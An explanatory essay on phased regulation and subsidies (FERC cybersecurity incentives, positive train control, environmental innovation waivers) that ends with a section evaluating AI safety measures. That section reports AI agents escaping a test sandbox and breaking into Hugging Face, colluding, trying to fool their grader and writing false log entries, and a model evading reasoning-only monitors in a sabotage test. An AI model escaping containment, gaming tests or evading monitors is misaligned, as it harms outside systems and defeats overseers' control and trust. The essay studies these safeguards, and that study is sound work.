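In 2021 Congress told the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which regulates interstate electricity prices, to reward utilities for spending on cybersecurity. FERC's *Incentives for Advanced Cybersecurity Investment* (2023) limits the reward to voluntary spending. This includes spending to comply early with an approved security standard, but the reward ends when the standard becomes compulsory.

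Utilities normally recover running costs from customers without making a profit on them. Under the scheme, a utility can instead recover cybersecurity costs over up to five years and earn a return on the part it has not yet recovered. Suppose it spends $3 million and recovers $600,000 a year. With an allowed return of 10%, it would earn $900,000 over the five years. If financing the unrecovered balance costs 8% a year, it keeps only $180,000 of that, before any legal fees.

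The commission had also proposed raising the allowed return on cybersecurity investments by two percentage points. Utilities supported this, but consumer groups and several state regulators thought it too generous, and the commission dropped it. Michigan's regulator argued that the financial risk of a cyberattack was already a much stronger reason to invest. Others said utilities were already spending heavily, including $137 million by Duke Energy. If these critics were right, most of the extra return would have gone to investments that utilities would have made anyway.

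By September 2024, nearly 15 months after the scheme took effect, no utility had applied, according to Morgan Lewis' *Why Haven't FERC Cybersecurity Incentives Incentivized Cybersecurity Investments by Electric Utilities* (2024). The law firm blamed the risk of an expensive legal dispute over an application and a reward too small to encourage the investment Congress wanted. It also noted that the commission had approved only two kinds of spending in advance: joining a government program for sharing information about threats, and monitoring a utility's internal networks. But the lack of applications doesn't show that utilities were spending too little on security, because they could recover their ordinary costs without applying.

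The scheme would also have produced little evidence about security. The commission considered paying for results but decided that it was too hard to tell whether a cybersecurity investment had succeeded. Instead, utilities have to report each year what they bought and how they accounted for it. Those reports could show that a utility had installed network monitoring, but not whether the monitoring had stopped an attack.

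### Delay, fairness and captive evidence

A subsidy can encourage firms to wait for it. The FAA's subsidy excluded aircraft that already had the equipment, so owners who had acted early paid the full price. An owner who waited for the second round could claim $500, while one who installed the equipment between rounds without a reservation got nothing. FERC similarly limited most rewards to spending that began no more than three months before the application. Such limits avoid paying firms for what they have already done, but they also discourage firms from acting before a subsidy is available.

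One answer is to pay early adopters as well. If half of a fleet already has the equipment, this could double the cost of the program without adding any installations. It might still be worthwhile if the government expects to introduce similar rules later, because firms would learn that they lose nothing by acting early. A cheaper answer is to announce at the start that the subsidy will shrink each year. Regulators in Maryland and Pennsylvania suggested something like this for the cybersecurity scheme.

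FERC acknowledged that the industry teams who draft security standards might set longer deadlines so that utilities could collect early-compliance rewards for longer. It said it would check whether each deadline was reasonable. Paying the rewards for a fixed period, regardless of the deadline, would do more to reduce that incentive.

Many people also object to paying firms to obey the law. If a factory pollutes a river, subsidizing its filter makes taxpayers pay for a problem the factory created and keeps its products artificially cheap. The objection is weaker for ADS-B, because an owner's equipment also helps controllers and other pilots. A subsidy to a firm that would have complied anyway transfers money from taxpayers to the firm, whereas money spent on a useless device is wasted. The transfer may still be unfair, and the taxes that fund it discourage some useful activity.

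The most serious problem for an unproven measure is that evidence comes from people who need the measure to look successful, which critics call captive evidence. A company that hopes for another grant has a reason to play down bad results, and so do the officials who chose it. The Department of Energy's leaders kept paying for coal projects that had missed their milestones, which shows reluctance to give up on a project but not false reporting. A company that fears a requirement may be biased toward making the measure look unsuccessful.

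A government can reduce both biases by paying an independent tester and publishing the results whatever they are. It should also pay the company for completing the test, whether or not the measure passes. If payment depends on success, the company has a reason to hide failure. But a company paid the same for a careless test as for a thorough one has little reason to do the work well, so the contract needs to specify in advance what the company must measure and how long the test must last.

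## Phased requirements and whether the time is used for testing

Governments can also make an unproven measure compulsory in stages. This costs taxpayers nothing directly, but people go without some protection while they wait, and the delay produces evidence only if someone tests the measure during that time.

### Four ways to set the stages

Most phased requirements set a date for compliance, which gives firms time to develop the measure, order parts and spread the cost. The date does not by itself produce evidence about whether the measure works, because a firm can use the time to develop it, lobby for a later date or do nothing. Ashford, Ayers and Stone (1985) write in *Using Regulation to Change the Market for Innovation* that phased schedules let an industry respond in time but may prompt only small improvements in technology.

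A government can instead start with one class of firm, usually the largest, so that smaller firms can later buy equipment that others have already made reliable. Positive train control (PTC), which stops trains automatically, costs about $55,000 per locomotive. Some small American railroads use locomotives worth only $75,000, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Positive Train Control (PTC)*, a briefing for Congress. The FRA, the railroad safety regulator, gave smaller railroads until 2020 to equip their locomotives, five years after the original deadline for large ones. A regulator can use such a gap to compare firms that have the measure with firms that don't yet have it. But large and small firms differ in many ways, so the regulator also needs data on both groups from before the requirement.

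A requirement can also be phased in by share of output. The 1984 passive-restraint rule, for example, covered a rising percentage of each carmaker's new cars. The firm can start with the products that are easiest to change. Products with and without the measure can then be compared more fairly, because the same firm makes both in the same year, unless it equips only its most expensive models. Choosing the first models or sites at random would solve that problem but take away much of the firm's flexibility.

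Finally, the start of a stage can depend on the measure passing a test. This protects firms from installing something that has already failed on a small scale. However, a firm that doesn't want the measure has a reason to delay the test or do it badly. The incentive is better when passing gives the firm something it wants. A drug company, for example, runs trials because it cannot sell a new drug until it has shown that the drug works.

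### Train control and the 2008 law

PTC links a computer on the train to the signals, switches and control center by radio. If the driver doesn't stop for a red signal or slow down enough for a curve, the computer applies the brakes. Burlington Northern tried an early version on 250 miles of track in Minnesota from 1987 to 1992, according to Inside GNSS's *Positive Train Control Postponed* (2015). The technology worked but was too expensive to install nationwide. In 1998 the FRA told accident investigators that it was waiting for a cheaper system. It worried that the expense would lead to cuts in passenger service and push travelers onto more dangerous forms of transport.

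On 12 September 2008 a commuter train passed a red signal in Chatsworth, Los Angeles, and hit a freight train, killing 25 people. The driver had apparently been texting. The Rail Safety Improvement Act, which became law 34 days later, required PTC by the end of 2015 on main lines carrying passengers and busy freight lines carrying certain toxic gases. Congress prescribed results rather than a design. The system had to prevent collisions between trains, derailments from excessive speed, entry into work zones and movement through a switch left in the wrong position. It also had to work when one railroad's train ran on another's track.

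The Federal Railroad Administration's *Positive Train Control Systems* (2012), which amended its rule, states that the agency had long supported the technology but had reservations about an immediate mandate. GAO's *Positive Train Control* (2013) gives the FRA's estimates as $13.2 billion in costs and $674 million in safety benefits, a ratio of nearly 20 to 1. GAO doubted the precision of these figures because some of the data were ten years old, but agreed that the costs exceeded the benefits. The FRA also estimated annual maintenance costs at $850 million and annual safety benefits at $90 million. By these estimates, maintenance alone would have cost the railroads about nine times the value of the safety benefits.

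The benefits were small mainly because trespassers and people at road crossings account for about 95% of railroad deaths, and PTC does not address either. Supporters looked for other gains. Progressive Railroading's *Chlorine Institute to FRA* (2010) reports that a study for the institute, whose members ship toxic gas by rail, claimed the FRA had underestimated the net benefits by more than $12 billion. The institute expected railroads to pass the cost on to its members, so it had a reason to argue that the railroads would profit. The Association of American Railroads replied with a study by Oliver Wyman, the consultancy it later used against ECP brakes. Progressive Railroading's *PTC will not provide 'substantial' business benefits to railroads, AAR says* (2010) reports that this study found no substantial commercial gain and warned that PTC would draw money away from other safety technology.

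The deadline may have reduced the gains. The FRA thought railroads might eventually save $4 billion a year, but mostly with a more advanced system that tracks all trains continuously and helps dispatchers schedule them. Railroads told GAO they chose to add PTC to their existing signals because this was the more feasible way to meet the deadline. The advanced system also cost more, so they might have rejected it even without the deadline.

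### Why the railroads missed the first deadline

PTC needed more than 20 major components, and many did not exist in 2008. By the end of 2012 the railroads had spent $2.8 billion and installed about a third of the trackside radio units, but had fully equipped less than 1% of the locomotives. The server meant to connect the trains with the control centers was still in development. To save time, some railroads began installing equipment on locomotives before the software was ready. They then had to take those locomotives out of service a second time, which cost more than waiting would have.

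Commuter railroads also struggled to buy radio spectrum in big cities. The Federal Communications Commission, which manages the spectrum, told them they could get it from existing license holders. In 2013 it asked railroads to stop building radio towers that had not gone through environmental review, which caused a delay the FRA had not foreseen.

These objections were about feasibility, and they turned out to be largely correct. Amtrak, the national passenger railroad, had needed five years to take an earlier system from its first demonstration to regular service on a single line in Michigan. The 2008 law allowed seven years for a network of about 60,000 miles.

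Under the law, a railroad could not use PTC in regular service until the FRA had approved its safety plan, which included the results of field tests. But a railroad without approval could keep running trains without PTC until the deadline, so it lost little by applying late. By August 2013, only one railroad had submitted a final plan. The FRA had ten specialists and a supervisor to review 37 railroads' plans, each hundreds of pages long, and expected each review to take six to nine months. The shared deadline encouraged railroads to submit their plans at about the same time.

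For most of the seven years, the regulator did not know in detail which railroads were behind schedule. GAO's *Positive Train Control* (2015) found that railroads' annual reports often left out the problems they had encountered. The FRA did not set up a task force to collect better data until May 2015. By then, 20 of the 29 railroads GAO interviewed expected to finish one to five years late.

### The extensions to 2018 and 2020

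GAO had recommended letting the FRA extend the deadline case by case for railroads that could show they needed more time. One freight railroad objected that this would penalize companies that finished on time. In October 2015, after heavy industry lobbying, Congress postponed the deadline for every railroad to the end of 2018.

The law allowed up to two more years for railroads that met six conditions, according to the U.S. Department of Transportation. They had to have installed all the hardware and acquired their spectrum by the end of 2018. The largest railroads also had to be using PTC on most of their lines, at least as a demonstration. The department said the FRA had to approve any request that met the conditions, but that a railroad could use the extra time only for software, testing and other operational work. This phase was better than the first because a railroad had to show real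 progress to get more time.

The FRA could also fine railroads that fell behind. Transport Topics' *US Regulators Warn Railroads About New Safety Deadline* reports that the fine for failing to submit a plan by January 2016 could be at least $5,000 a day. Railroads' forecasts were still too optimistic. According to *PTC Statutory Timeline* (2016), 81% of railroads expected to have the system installed by the end of 2018. By mid-2018 it was running on 66% of the required freight miles but a much smaller share of the passenger network. Possibly every railroad was going to ask for more time, mostly to finish testing.

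On 29 December 2020, two days before the final deadline, the Federal Railroad Administration (2020) announced that PTC was operating on all 57,536 required miles. The U.S. Department of Transportation told Congress that the industry had spent more than $14 billion. The federal government had provided about $3.4 billion in grants and loans. Most of the early federal money went to commuter lines, including a $967 million loan to two New York railroads. Because loans must be repaid, the federal share of the cost was smaller than $3.4 billion, though state and local taxpayers also support commuter railroads.

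### What the extra five years bought

Several trains crashed while the railroads were installing positive train control (PTC). In December 2013, a commuter train entered a 30 mph curve in the Bronx at 82 mph, and four passengers died. In May 2015, an Amtrak train derailed in Philadelphia at 106 mph on a 50 mph curve, killing eight. Investigators concluded that PTC would have prevented the Philadelphia crash. But both of these crashes happened before the original deadline, so the extension did not cause them.

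Two fatal crashes happened during the extension. In December 2017 an Amtrak train took a curve too fast near DuPont, Washington, and three passengers died. Investigators again found that PTC would have prevented the crash. In February 2018 another Amtrak train ran through a switch left in the wrong position in South Carolina and hit a parked freight train, killing two crew members. PTC was being installed in both places, and in South Carolina the railroad had turned off the ordinary signals to upgrade them for it. A firm 2015 deadline might not have prevented these deaths, because the system might still not have been ready or the trains might have kept running without it.

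By the FRA's figures, five years without PTC would have lost at most $450 million in safety benefits, and less in practice because many lines already had it. The railroads saved part of the $850 million annual maintenance bill during the delay. On these figures the delay saved more than it lost, but the same comparison would also have favored canceling PTC altogether, which Congress had decided against.

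A better argument for the delay is that the railroads needed time to make the system reliable. After a 2011 collision in China killed 40 passengers, investigators found that the train control system had not been tested enough. In Spain in 2013, a train derailed and killed 79 people after its operators had turned off a control system that kept malfunctioning. American railroads used some of the extra time to test their system in normal service. Metro-North, the railroad in the Bronx crash, ran more than 151,500 trains fully under PTC between August 2019 and November 2020, according to its parent agency, the MTA (2020).

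Those runs show that the equipment worked in daily use, but not how many accidents it prevented. The gradual rollout could have provided that evidence. The Congressional Research Service expected PTC to prevent less than 2% of about 2,000 collisions and derailments a year, or fewer than 40. Suppose PTC could prevent 30 accidents a year, and half of all traffic runs under it for a year. If PTC had no effect, about 15 of these accidents would happen in each half of the traffic, and a result of 15 without PTC and 2 with it would arise by chance only about once in 850 comparisons. Researchers would have to allow for differences between lines equipped early and late, but the effect should be large enough to see. The conditions for an extension did not include such a comparison.

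Congress could also have required cheaper protection in the meantime. Some railroads had used automatic speed control for decades, and it would have slowed the train that crashed in the Bronx. After the crash, the FRA ordered Metro-North to add speed control and to put a second crew member on duty at certain places until the system was in place. Such orders make a long phase less dangerous, but they take money and engineers away from the main project.

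### Extra time for firms that try something new

American environmental law offers another kind of phase, called an innovation waiver. A firm can miss a pollution deadline without penalty while it tries an unproven method that promises cleaner results or the same results at a lower cost. Congress added waivers to the Clean Air Act and Clean Water Act in 1977, and to the law on hazardous waste in 1984. Ashford and colleagues describe these terms:

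| Waiver | Longest period | If the method fails |
|---|---|---|
| Clean Air Act, new plants | Seven years from the waiver or four from the plant's opening, whichever is sooner | Up to three years without penalty to install ordinary equipment |
| Clean Air Act, existing plants | Five years after the normal deadline | No further time |
| Clean Water Act, existing plants | Until July 1987 | The EPA may choose not to fine |
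| Hazardous waste | One year, renewable three times | The law does not specify |

Hardly anyone used the air-pollution waivers. By January 1980 the EPA had approved none of the five applications it had received for new plants and one of about 18 for existing plants. An applicant for a new plant had to show that its method was not yet "adequately demonstrated" but also that it "will operate effectively", which seemed contradictory. The EPA gave no guidance on where the line between the two was. Its enforcement office, which handled the applications, expected many firms to apply in order to delay compliance, and it interpreted the law narrowly. Some applicants did treat the waiver as an automatic exemption from fines, but far fewer firms applied than the office had expected.

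Firms also thought the deadlines were too short for a really new process. They could sometimes get a delay in easier ways, such as seeking a variance or influencing how officials wrote the rules. A firm with an existing plant could also spend heavily on a new method, fail, and then face penalties with no time left to install the ordinary equipment.

Pennsylvania Electric's Homer City plant shows how a waiver could work. In 1977 the company proposed to remove sulfur from coal before burning it, instead of cleaning the smoke afterwards. The EPA took several years to decide that this was innovative. The new process cut emissions from over 3.0 pounds of sulfur dioxide per million British thermal units of heat to 1.4. The limit was 1.2, so the company had made at least 89% of the required cut. The EPA did not fine it, partly because it had made an honest effort and partly because its method was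 expected to use less energy and produce less waste than a conventional scrubber.

Ashford and colleagues call this a "fail-soft" approach and want regulators to use it generally. In an invented example, ordinary equipment costs a firm 10. A new method costs 6 and has a 70% chance of working. If it fails, the firm must buy the ordinary equipment as well and pay a fine:

expected cost = 6 + 0.3 × (10 + fine)

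With no fine, the new method costs 9 on average, so it is worth trying. A fine of 5 raises this to 10.5, so the firm will choose the ordinary equipment and the government will never learn whether the new method works.

A firm may pretend to try a new method just to delay complying. Ashford and colleagues propose that regulators monitor progress closely and charge the firm whatever it saves by complying late. If the charge in the example is 1, the new method costs 9.3 on average and is still worth trying, but a firm that only wants to delay gains nothing. Ashford and colleagues' case for waivers is plausible, but the evidence is limited to one survey after three years and one well-documented plant.

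The hazardous-waste permit was closer to a proper trial. The applicant did not have to prove beforehand that its method was feasible. The EPA would review the permit each year, stop the work if it became dangerous, and allow only as much waste as it needed to judge the method's performance. This limited the harm from failure, but a firm risked losing its investment if the EPA stopped the trial too early.

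### When a phase produces evidence

A phase is much more likely to produce evidence if the government names the test at the start, as in a good demonstration contract, and states what result would change the requirement. Homer City had a numerical limit, so everyone could see how narrowly the plant missed it. The PTC law included a test of whether the equipment worked but not of whether accidents fell, and the extra years produced evidence mainly about the equipment.

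The results also need to be public. Firms due to comply later can then avoid the mistakes of those that went first, and the regulator can judge whether a delay is due to a difficult problem or a company's slow work. Firms may fairly ask to keep their designs secret, but that is rarely a reason to withhold how often a device failed.

Whether firms test a measure also depends on the default outcome if nobody produces a result. Suppose a measure would cost a firm 100 over its lifetime and a good test costs 2. If the requirement lapses unless someone proves that the measure works, the firm has no reason to pay for the test. If the requirement takes effect unless a test shows that the measure fails, testing is worthwhile for any firm that sees more than a 2% chance of showing this. Congress chose the first default for ECP brakes, and the railroads had little to gain by supplying data. Under the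 second default, an inconclusive test would leave firms paying for a measure that may be useless. Firms would also have a reason to want the measure to fail, which makes an independent tester more important.

Finally, firms should pay for delay. At 5% interest, a railroad that puts off $1 billion of spending for a year saves $50 million. The FRA's $5,000 daily fine for not filing a plan came to about $1.8 million a year, which might persuade a railroad to file the plan but not to install PTC sooner. A charge equal to the savings would remove the advantage of waiting and would be fairer to firms that finished on time. For commuter railroads, the money would come from passengers and taxpayers, so grants tied to milestones might work better. The charge should stop while a completed safety plan waits for review, because firms shouldn't pay for delays that the government causes.

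## The safety measures asked of AI developers, and the evidence that they work

Governments and researchers want AI developers to adopt a range of safety measures. Most of these already exist in some form, and several do well in tests. But according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review by an international group of experts, there is little evidence that they reduce harm in real use, partly because companies report few incidents. Measures that do well in tests can still fail in use. For example, ships' ballast-water systems passed their approval tests but then often missed the standard in service.

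Much of the recent evidence comes from OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT. In July 2026 its models escaped from a test and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. In September OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, its most capable model yet, and published detailed results on how well some of its safeguards work. The company ran most of these tests itself.

### Tests for dangerous capabilities

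Before releasing a model (the trained program behind a chatbot or other AI system), developers test whether it can do dangerous things, such as break into computers or help a novice make a biological weapon. Many companies have published safety frameworks that promise tighter security, closer monitoring or, in some cases, no release if the tests show that a model has reached a certain level of dangerous ability. The European Union's code of practice asks developers of the most advanced models to run such tests. California's 2025 law SB 53 requires frontier developers to be open about their frameworks.

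A capability test succeeds if it predicts what the model can do outside the laboratory and the company acts on the result. Companies have sometimes acted on such results. In 2025 several tightened their safeguards because they could not rule out that a new model had reached a dangerous level. In August 2026 OpenAI kept many projects involving the model Astra on hold until they met stricter security rules, because it thought Astra might have reached "Critical", OpenAI's top level for hacking ability.

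Standard test scores can be poor predictors of how safely a model behaves in use. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a study of models trained to sound warm. These models were 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as giving unsafe medical advice, yet they scored about as well on standard tests as more reliable models. In another study, models with strong test scores still gave some unsafe or ambiguous answers when people asked them medical questions.

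The test itself can also be faulty. ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks, measures whether a model can turn a known software flaw into a working attack. OpenAI found that no model had ever solved 198 of them, and some of these are probably impossible. If all 198 are impossible, the highest achievable score is 78%, and a company could conclude that a model is safe when its score is low partly because of the faulty tasks.

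### Isolation of models under test

Developers run dangerous tests in a sandbox, a closed computing environment meant to keep the model away from the internet and the company's other systems. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) lists secure testing infrastructure among its priorities. A sandbox succeeds if the model reaches nothing outside it, or if staff notice an attempt to do so and stop it before it harms anyone.

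In July 2026, OpenAI's sandbox failed to contain AI agents, which are models that use tools to carry out tasks. OpenAI was testing the agents on ExploitGym. To measure their full ability, it had switched off the safeguards it uses in its products for the test and relied on the sandbox to contain them. The agents escaped through a shared internal service and broke into Hugging Face, where they ran code on 41 production machines and downloaded four private collections of code. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes most of the activity to an unreleased research model about as large as GPT-5.6 Sol, the company's leading product at the time.

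The company had several warnings, according to a technical report that OpenAI published in August:

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 26 May | Agents in training reach the internet without permission; around this time, an internal team notices some of this activity |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raises an alert, but on-call staff advise that the test need not stop |
| 5 July | Staff find that agents have taken control of the shared service, and begin repairs |
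| 7 July | Hacking tests resume |
| 8 July | Agents reach the internet again |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face |
| 19 July | OpenAI detects suspicious activity on its own systems |
| 20 July | OpenAI links the activity to the breach and starts to contain it |

OpenAI might have prevented the breach by stopping the tests in June or keeping them closed after 5 July. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) emphasizes these missed chances, and OpenAI concedes that some early signals could have prompted a faster response.

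The separation between agents also failed. OpenAI had meant each agent to work alone, but Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, found that about 1,200 of them exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 joined the attack. Faulty tasks seem to have contributed. The 198 unsolved tasks made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed, because agents that could not succeed honestly kept looking for other ways to pass.

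The breach is poor evidence against the safeguards that OpenAI had switched off. In preliminary experiments afterwards, the company found that models became over 100 times less likely to attack outside systems when it ran them with the software and standing instructions from its products. That is encouraging, but OpenAI designed the experiment after the incident. A hundredfold reduction may also not be enough. If the number of attackers had fallen in proportion, 7 of the 700 would have remained, and a single successful one could have done serious damage. (The number might have fallen further, since agents also drew one another into the attack.)

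Isolation can still limit harm a great deal. OpenAI's network controls stopped one agent's first attempt to reach the internet, though the agent then found another route. But a completely closed sandbox prevents useful work, since many tasks require an agent to install software or look something up. OpenAI has since added a second, independent layer of network controls and restricted the shared services. Its August report describes these changes but gives no results from attempts to defeat them.

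### Emergency shutdown

An emergency shutdown switch lets a developer quickly stop every running copy of a model. California's *Executive Order N-9-26*, which the governor signed in September 2026, asks officials whether such a switch is feasible and likely to work. The switch works if staff are willing to use it and can stop all copies within minutes, including modified ones that other teams are running. A company could test this with a drill, planting harmless programs on its machines and timing how long staff take to find and stop them.

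OpenAI's response in July took days rather than minutes. It began containment on 20 July and had shut down the known projects using that family of models by 23 July. Six days later, it found and stopped another version that few people were using. The attack on Hugging Face was already over by 20 July, so a faster shutdown that day would not have prevented it.

The decision on 27 June not to stop the test mattered more. Staff could have stopped it but judged that they didn't need to. People who run expensive experiments have good reason to hesitate, because most alarms are false and each stop wastes time and computing power. OpenAI has since told its teams to pause the activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that a serious alert is a false alarm. It was also building tools to find and halt tests across the company, and to stop a test automatically if nobody answers the alert. Making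 a pause the default will probably help more than a faster way to stop tests, though OpenAI has not yet shown how often staff follow the new rule.

### Monitoring of a model's written reasoning

Many models write out their reasoning, known as a chain of thought, before they act or answer. A second model can read it and alert staff to signs of cheating or sabotage. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, has urged the company to lead work on an industry standard for keeping this reasoning readable, according to Fortune's *Reports OpenAI's Astra model uses a new, more efficient AI architecture* (2026). He and other safety researchers worry that competitors will copy and extend the new design of OpenAI's Astra model until nobody can follow their models' reasoning.

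Monitoring succeeds if it catches most misbehavior in time for staff to act, without overwhelming them with false alarms. The July breach offers some evidence that monitoring can work. The agents often stated in their reasoning what they were doing, including when they tried to deceive the software that graded them. OpenAI claims that its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. This is plausible, but an attack is easier to detect after one has studied it, and staff might have dismissed the alert, as they did in June.

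The records that monitors read also have to be accurate. Wijk and colleagues found false entries, all on a small scale, in about 7% of the agent records they examined. OpenAI reported that it had observed no such attempt that changed the logs its monitors see. The two statements may refer to different records, and Wijk and colleagues had not seen OpenAI's report when they published theirs.

Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol, as OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) acknowledges. To measure this, the company gave Astra a task and asked a second model a question about what Astra had done, such as whether a hint had influenced its answer. The second model saw only the reasoning, only the actions, or everything. OpenAI scored its answers with a measure that combines two rates:

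score = share of real cases detected × share of innocent cases cleared

A monitor that detects 90% of real cases and clears 80% of innocent ones scores 0.72. One that flags everything detects every real case but scores zero because it clears no innocent ones.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that monitors that saw only the reasoning generally did worse with Astra than with Sol, mainly because Astra wrote less, and sometimes almost nothing. The gap mostly closed when Astra reasoned at length, but in some tests Astra still justified an answer as if it had reached it independently, when a hint had influenced it. Monitors that saw only actions did better with Astra, though partly because it hid its misbehavior less skillfully.

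Astra is also much better at controlling what it writes in its reasoning. OpenAI asked models to follow odd instructions while reasoning, such as using only lowercase letters. When the models' reasoning was of similar length, Astra complied 60.9% of the time, compared with 16.1% for Sol and 1.7% for the earlier GPT-5.5 Thinking. A model that can follow such instructions may also be able to keep incriminating material out of its reasoning. However, OpenAI found no sign that Astra could hide complex reasoning inside ordinary, unrelated text, so if a harmful task needs a lot of reasoning, there should still be evidence of it for a monitor to find.

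The best result came from a sabotage test in which OpenAI told Astra to do a normal programming job while secretly carrying out a harmful one, such as disabling a monitoring system. Astra often evaded monitors that read only its reasoning, but it almost never evaded a monitor that was designed for the test and could also see its actions.

That monitor was meant to catch as much as possible, with little regard for false alarms, but false alarms would be a serious problem in daily use. Suppose one task in 10,000 involves sabotage and a monitor wrongly flags 1% of innocent tasks. In a million tasks, it would raise about 10,000 false alarms and at most 100 real ones. OpenAI's working system therefore ranks alerts by priority, and Astra sometimes avoided the top priority, the level at which the security team is called in.

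OpenAI released Astra anyway, mainly because it seemed less likely to misbehave. In a simulation of more than 54,000 programming tasks from inside the company, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehavior as Sol. A monitor flags only the misbehavior it detects, so some of the improvement might reflect worse detection. Worse detection would explain all of the improvement only if the monitor caught about half as large a share of Astra's misbehavior as of Sol's, which seems unlikely if it also had access to the model's actions. OpenAI now monitors every use of Astra that involves tools, but it has not shown how much harm this prevents.

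### Independent audits and evaluators inside companies

An outside auditor can check whether a company's safety claims are true. California's governor has asked officials to consider requiring large frontier developers to host an independent verification organization (IVO) on their premises to carry out regular audits and tests. An audit succeeds if it finds problems the company missed or played down and the company then fixes them.

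OpenAI invited METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, and Redwood Research, which studies how to control them, to investigate the Hugging Face breach. Three researchers spent six days on site over three visits. There was far too much material to read, so they used AI tools, which they described as often unreliable, to analyze the agents' messages and about 1,300 records of individual runs. They took no payment but used about $400,000 of free computing credit.

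The 91-page report by Wijk and colleagues disagrees with OpenAI's about why the agents attacked Hugging Face. OpenAI describes the attack mainly as an attempt to steal the test's solutions. Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents already had a way to produce answers, and attacked mostly to learn how the scoring worked so that they could fool it. If this is right, better protection for the answers would not have removed the agents' main reason for attacking. Wijk and colleagues also got OpenAI to release more data by pointing out gaps in what it had provided.

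OpenAI set the limits of the outside investigation into how its agents hacked Hugging Face. Those limits excluded the earlier incidents in training and the company's plans to prevent another breach. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) notes that the outside investigators looked only at the days around the attack. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from their report, though they said nothing important to their conclusions was missing except where they noted it.

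Wijk and colleagues also said they worried that harsh criticism would discourage companies from inviting investigators in future. This influenced some of their decisions about drafting and redactions, they said, but they stood by their conclusions. A reader of *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning* on the forum LessWrong called the terms extremely restrictive and wanted investigators to have the access and editorial independence of those who study transport accidents. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR has called for deeper inquiries, which could take weeks or months. These would trace misbehavior to the training that caused it and check whether the company's remedy would work.

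Unlike evaluators who arrive after an accident, a permanent evaluator might see warnings such as the June alert as they happen, but it might also grow too close to the company. Nobody can yet compare the results of the two approaches. Outside checks on whether companies follow their own safety frameworks are still rare, and auditors have no common standard.

### Filters against misuse

A filter checks what users ask and what the model answers, and blocks anything that looks dangerous. Companies' safety frameworks often call for filters once a model could help someone make a weapon or attack computers. A good filter stops determined attackers even after many attempts and rarely blocks legitimate requests, such as a security researcher's.

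The *International AI Safety Report 2026* rates filters as very effective against accidental harm and ordinary misuse, but warns that some attacks still get past them. Researchers in one project collected over 60,000 attacks that made leading models break their companies' rules. Developers' own figures show that the success rate of a common type of attack fell across models released between May 2024 and August 2025, but was still fairly high when the attacker could try ten times.

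Developers also train the model itself to resist prompt injection attacks, in which someone hides instructions in a web page or document in the hope that an AI agent will read and obey them. On OpenAI's automated tests, the share of these attacks that the model failed to resist fell about eighteenfold with Astra, from 3.77% to 0.21%.

An attacker can keep trying, however. If each attempt were independent, the chance of at least one success would be:

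chance of success = 1 − (resistance rate)^attempts

After 100 attempts, the chance of at least one success would be about 98% at the old rate and 19% at the new one. These figures assume that attempts are independent, but real attackers learn from failures, and some attacks fail every time. OpenAI had also trained Astra against a similar automated attacker, so unfamiliar attacks might succeed more often. The company partly addressed this in a separate test of requests for harmful help, where half the attacks came from a system it had not used in training. Astra refused a high proportion of them.

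Developers can also filter a model's training data. Researchers have shown that removing certain material can keep a model from acquiring dangerous knowledge about biology. Filtering works better for a whole field of knowledge than for a narrow behavior, and huge collections of text are hard to sort without mistakes. It is particularly useful for models that anyone can download, because users can switch off a separate filter but cannot easily restore knowledge the model never had.

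These results support filters more strongly than most of the other measures. But a count of blocked requests would not show how much harm the filters prevent, because some users are only curious and others will find the information elsewhere. The rebates for aircraft equipment raised the same problem, because nobody knew how many owners would have installed the equipment without them.

### Written safety cases

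A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Makers of other dangerous technology have long written them, and some AI companies' safety frameworks now refer to them. A developer might argue that a model cannot help a novice make a weapon, or that it could but safeguards will stop it, and then give evidence for each step of the argument. The safety case is useful if an outside expert can find its weakest step and the company delays the release when that step fails.

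OpenAI's published case for releasing Astra has a similar structure. The company admits that Astra can sometimes evade monitors when told to, but argues that it seldom misbehaves without such instructions and that monitors with a full view catch nearly all sabotage. A critic can test each claim separately. The claim that Astra seldom misbehaves without such instructions is probably the weakest, because the model might behave better when it recognizes a test.

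Many arguments of this kind rely on layers of safeguards. An update to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) describes how developers combine several safeguards to limit the damage when one fails. Suppose each of three safeguards misses 10% of attacks. If their failures are independent, only 0.1% of attacks get past all three. But if half of the attacks each safeguard misses exploit a weakness they all share, just over 5% get through, about fifty times as many. OpenAI's controls had a shared weakness of this kind in July, because so much depended on one internal service. A safety case needs evidence that its layers fail independently, which is harder to collect than evidence about each layer.

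Developers cannot yet reliably estimate the chance that a model will cause a particular harm. Some researchers are trying to prove mathematically that a model meets certain conditions, but their methods do not work on large models. Others study a model's internal calculations for signs of deception, and experts disagree about how well this will work. So the argument in a safety case may be sound but rest on weak evidence. Safety cases are also too new for anyone to compare accident rates with and without them.

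### Marks that identify AI-generated content

The European Union's AI Act requires companies to mark AI-generated content so that machines can recognize it. Developers can add a watermark, a pattern in a picture, recording or text that software can detect but people usually don't notice. They can also attach metadata, a hidden note in the file that records where the content came from. A mark works if it survives ordinary editing and rarely appears on genuine content. It reduces harm only if platforms check for it and people believe fewer fakes as a result.

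The *International AI Safety Report 2026* considers marks on AI-generated content useful for tracing it, but people can remove or forge them. Because marks can be removed, the absence of one proves little. Suppose half of 1,000 pictures are AI-generated and 60% of those still have a readable mark. Software would correctly identify 300 of them, but 200 of the remaining 700 pictures, or about 29%, would also be AI-generated. If viewers assume that unmarked pictures are genuine, the marks could even help those 200 deceive people. Someone could also discredit a real photograph by adding a mark to it.

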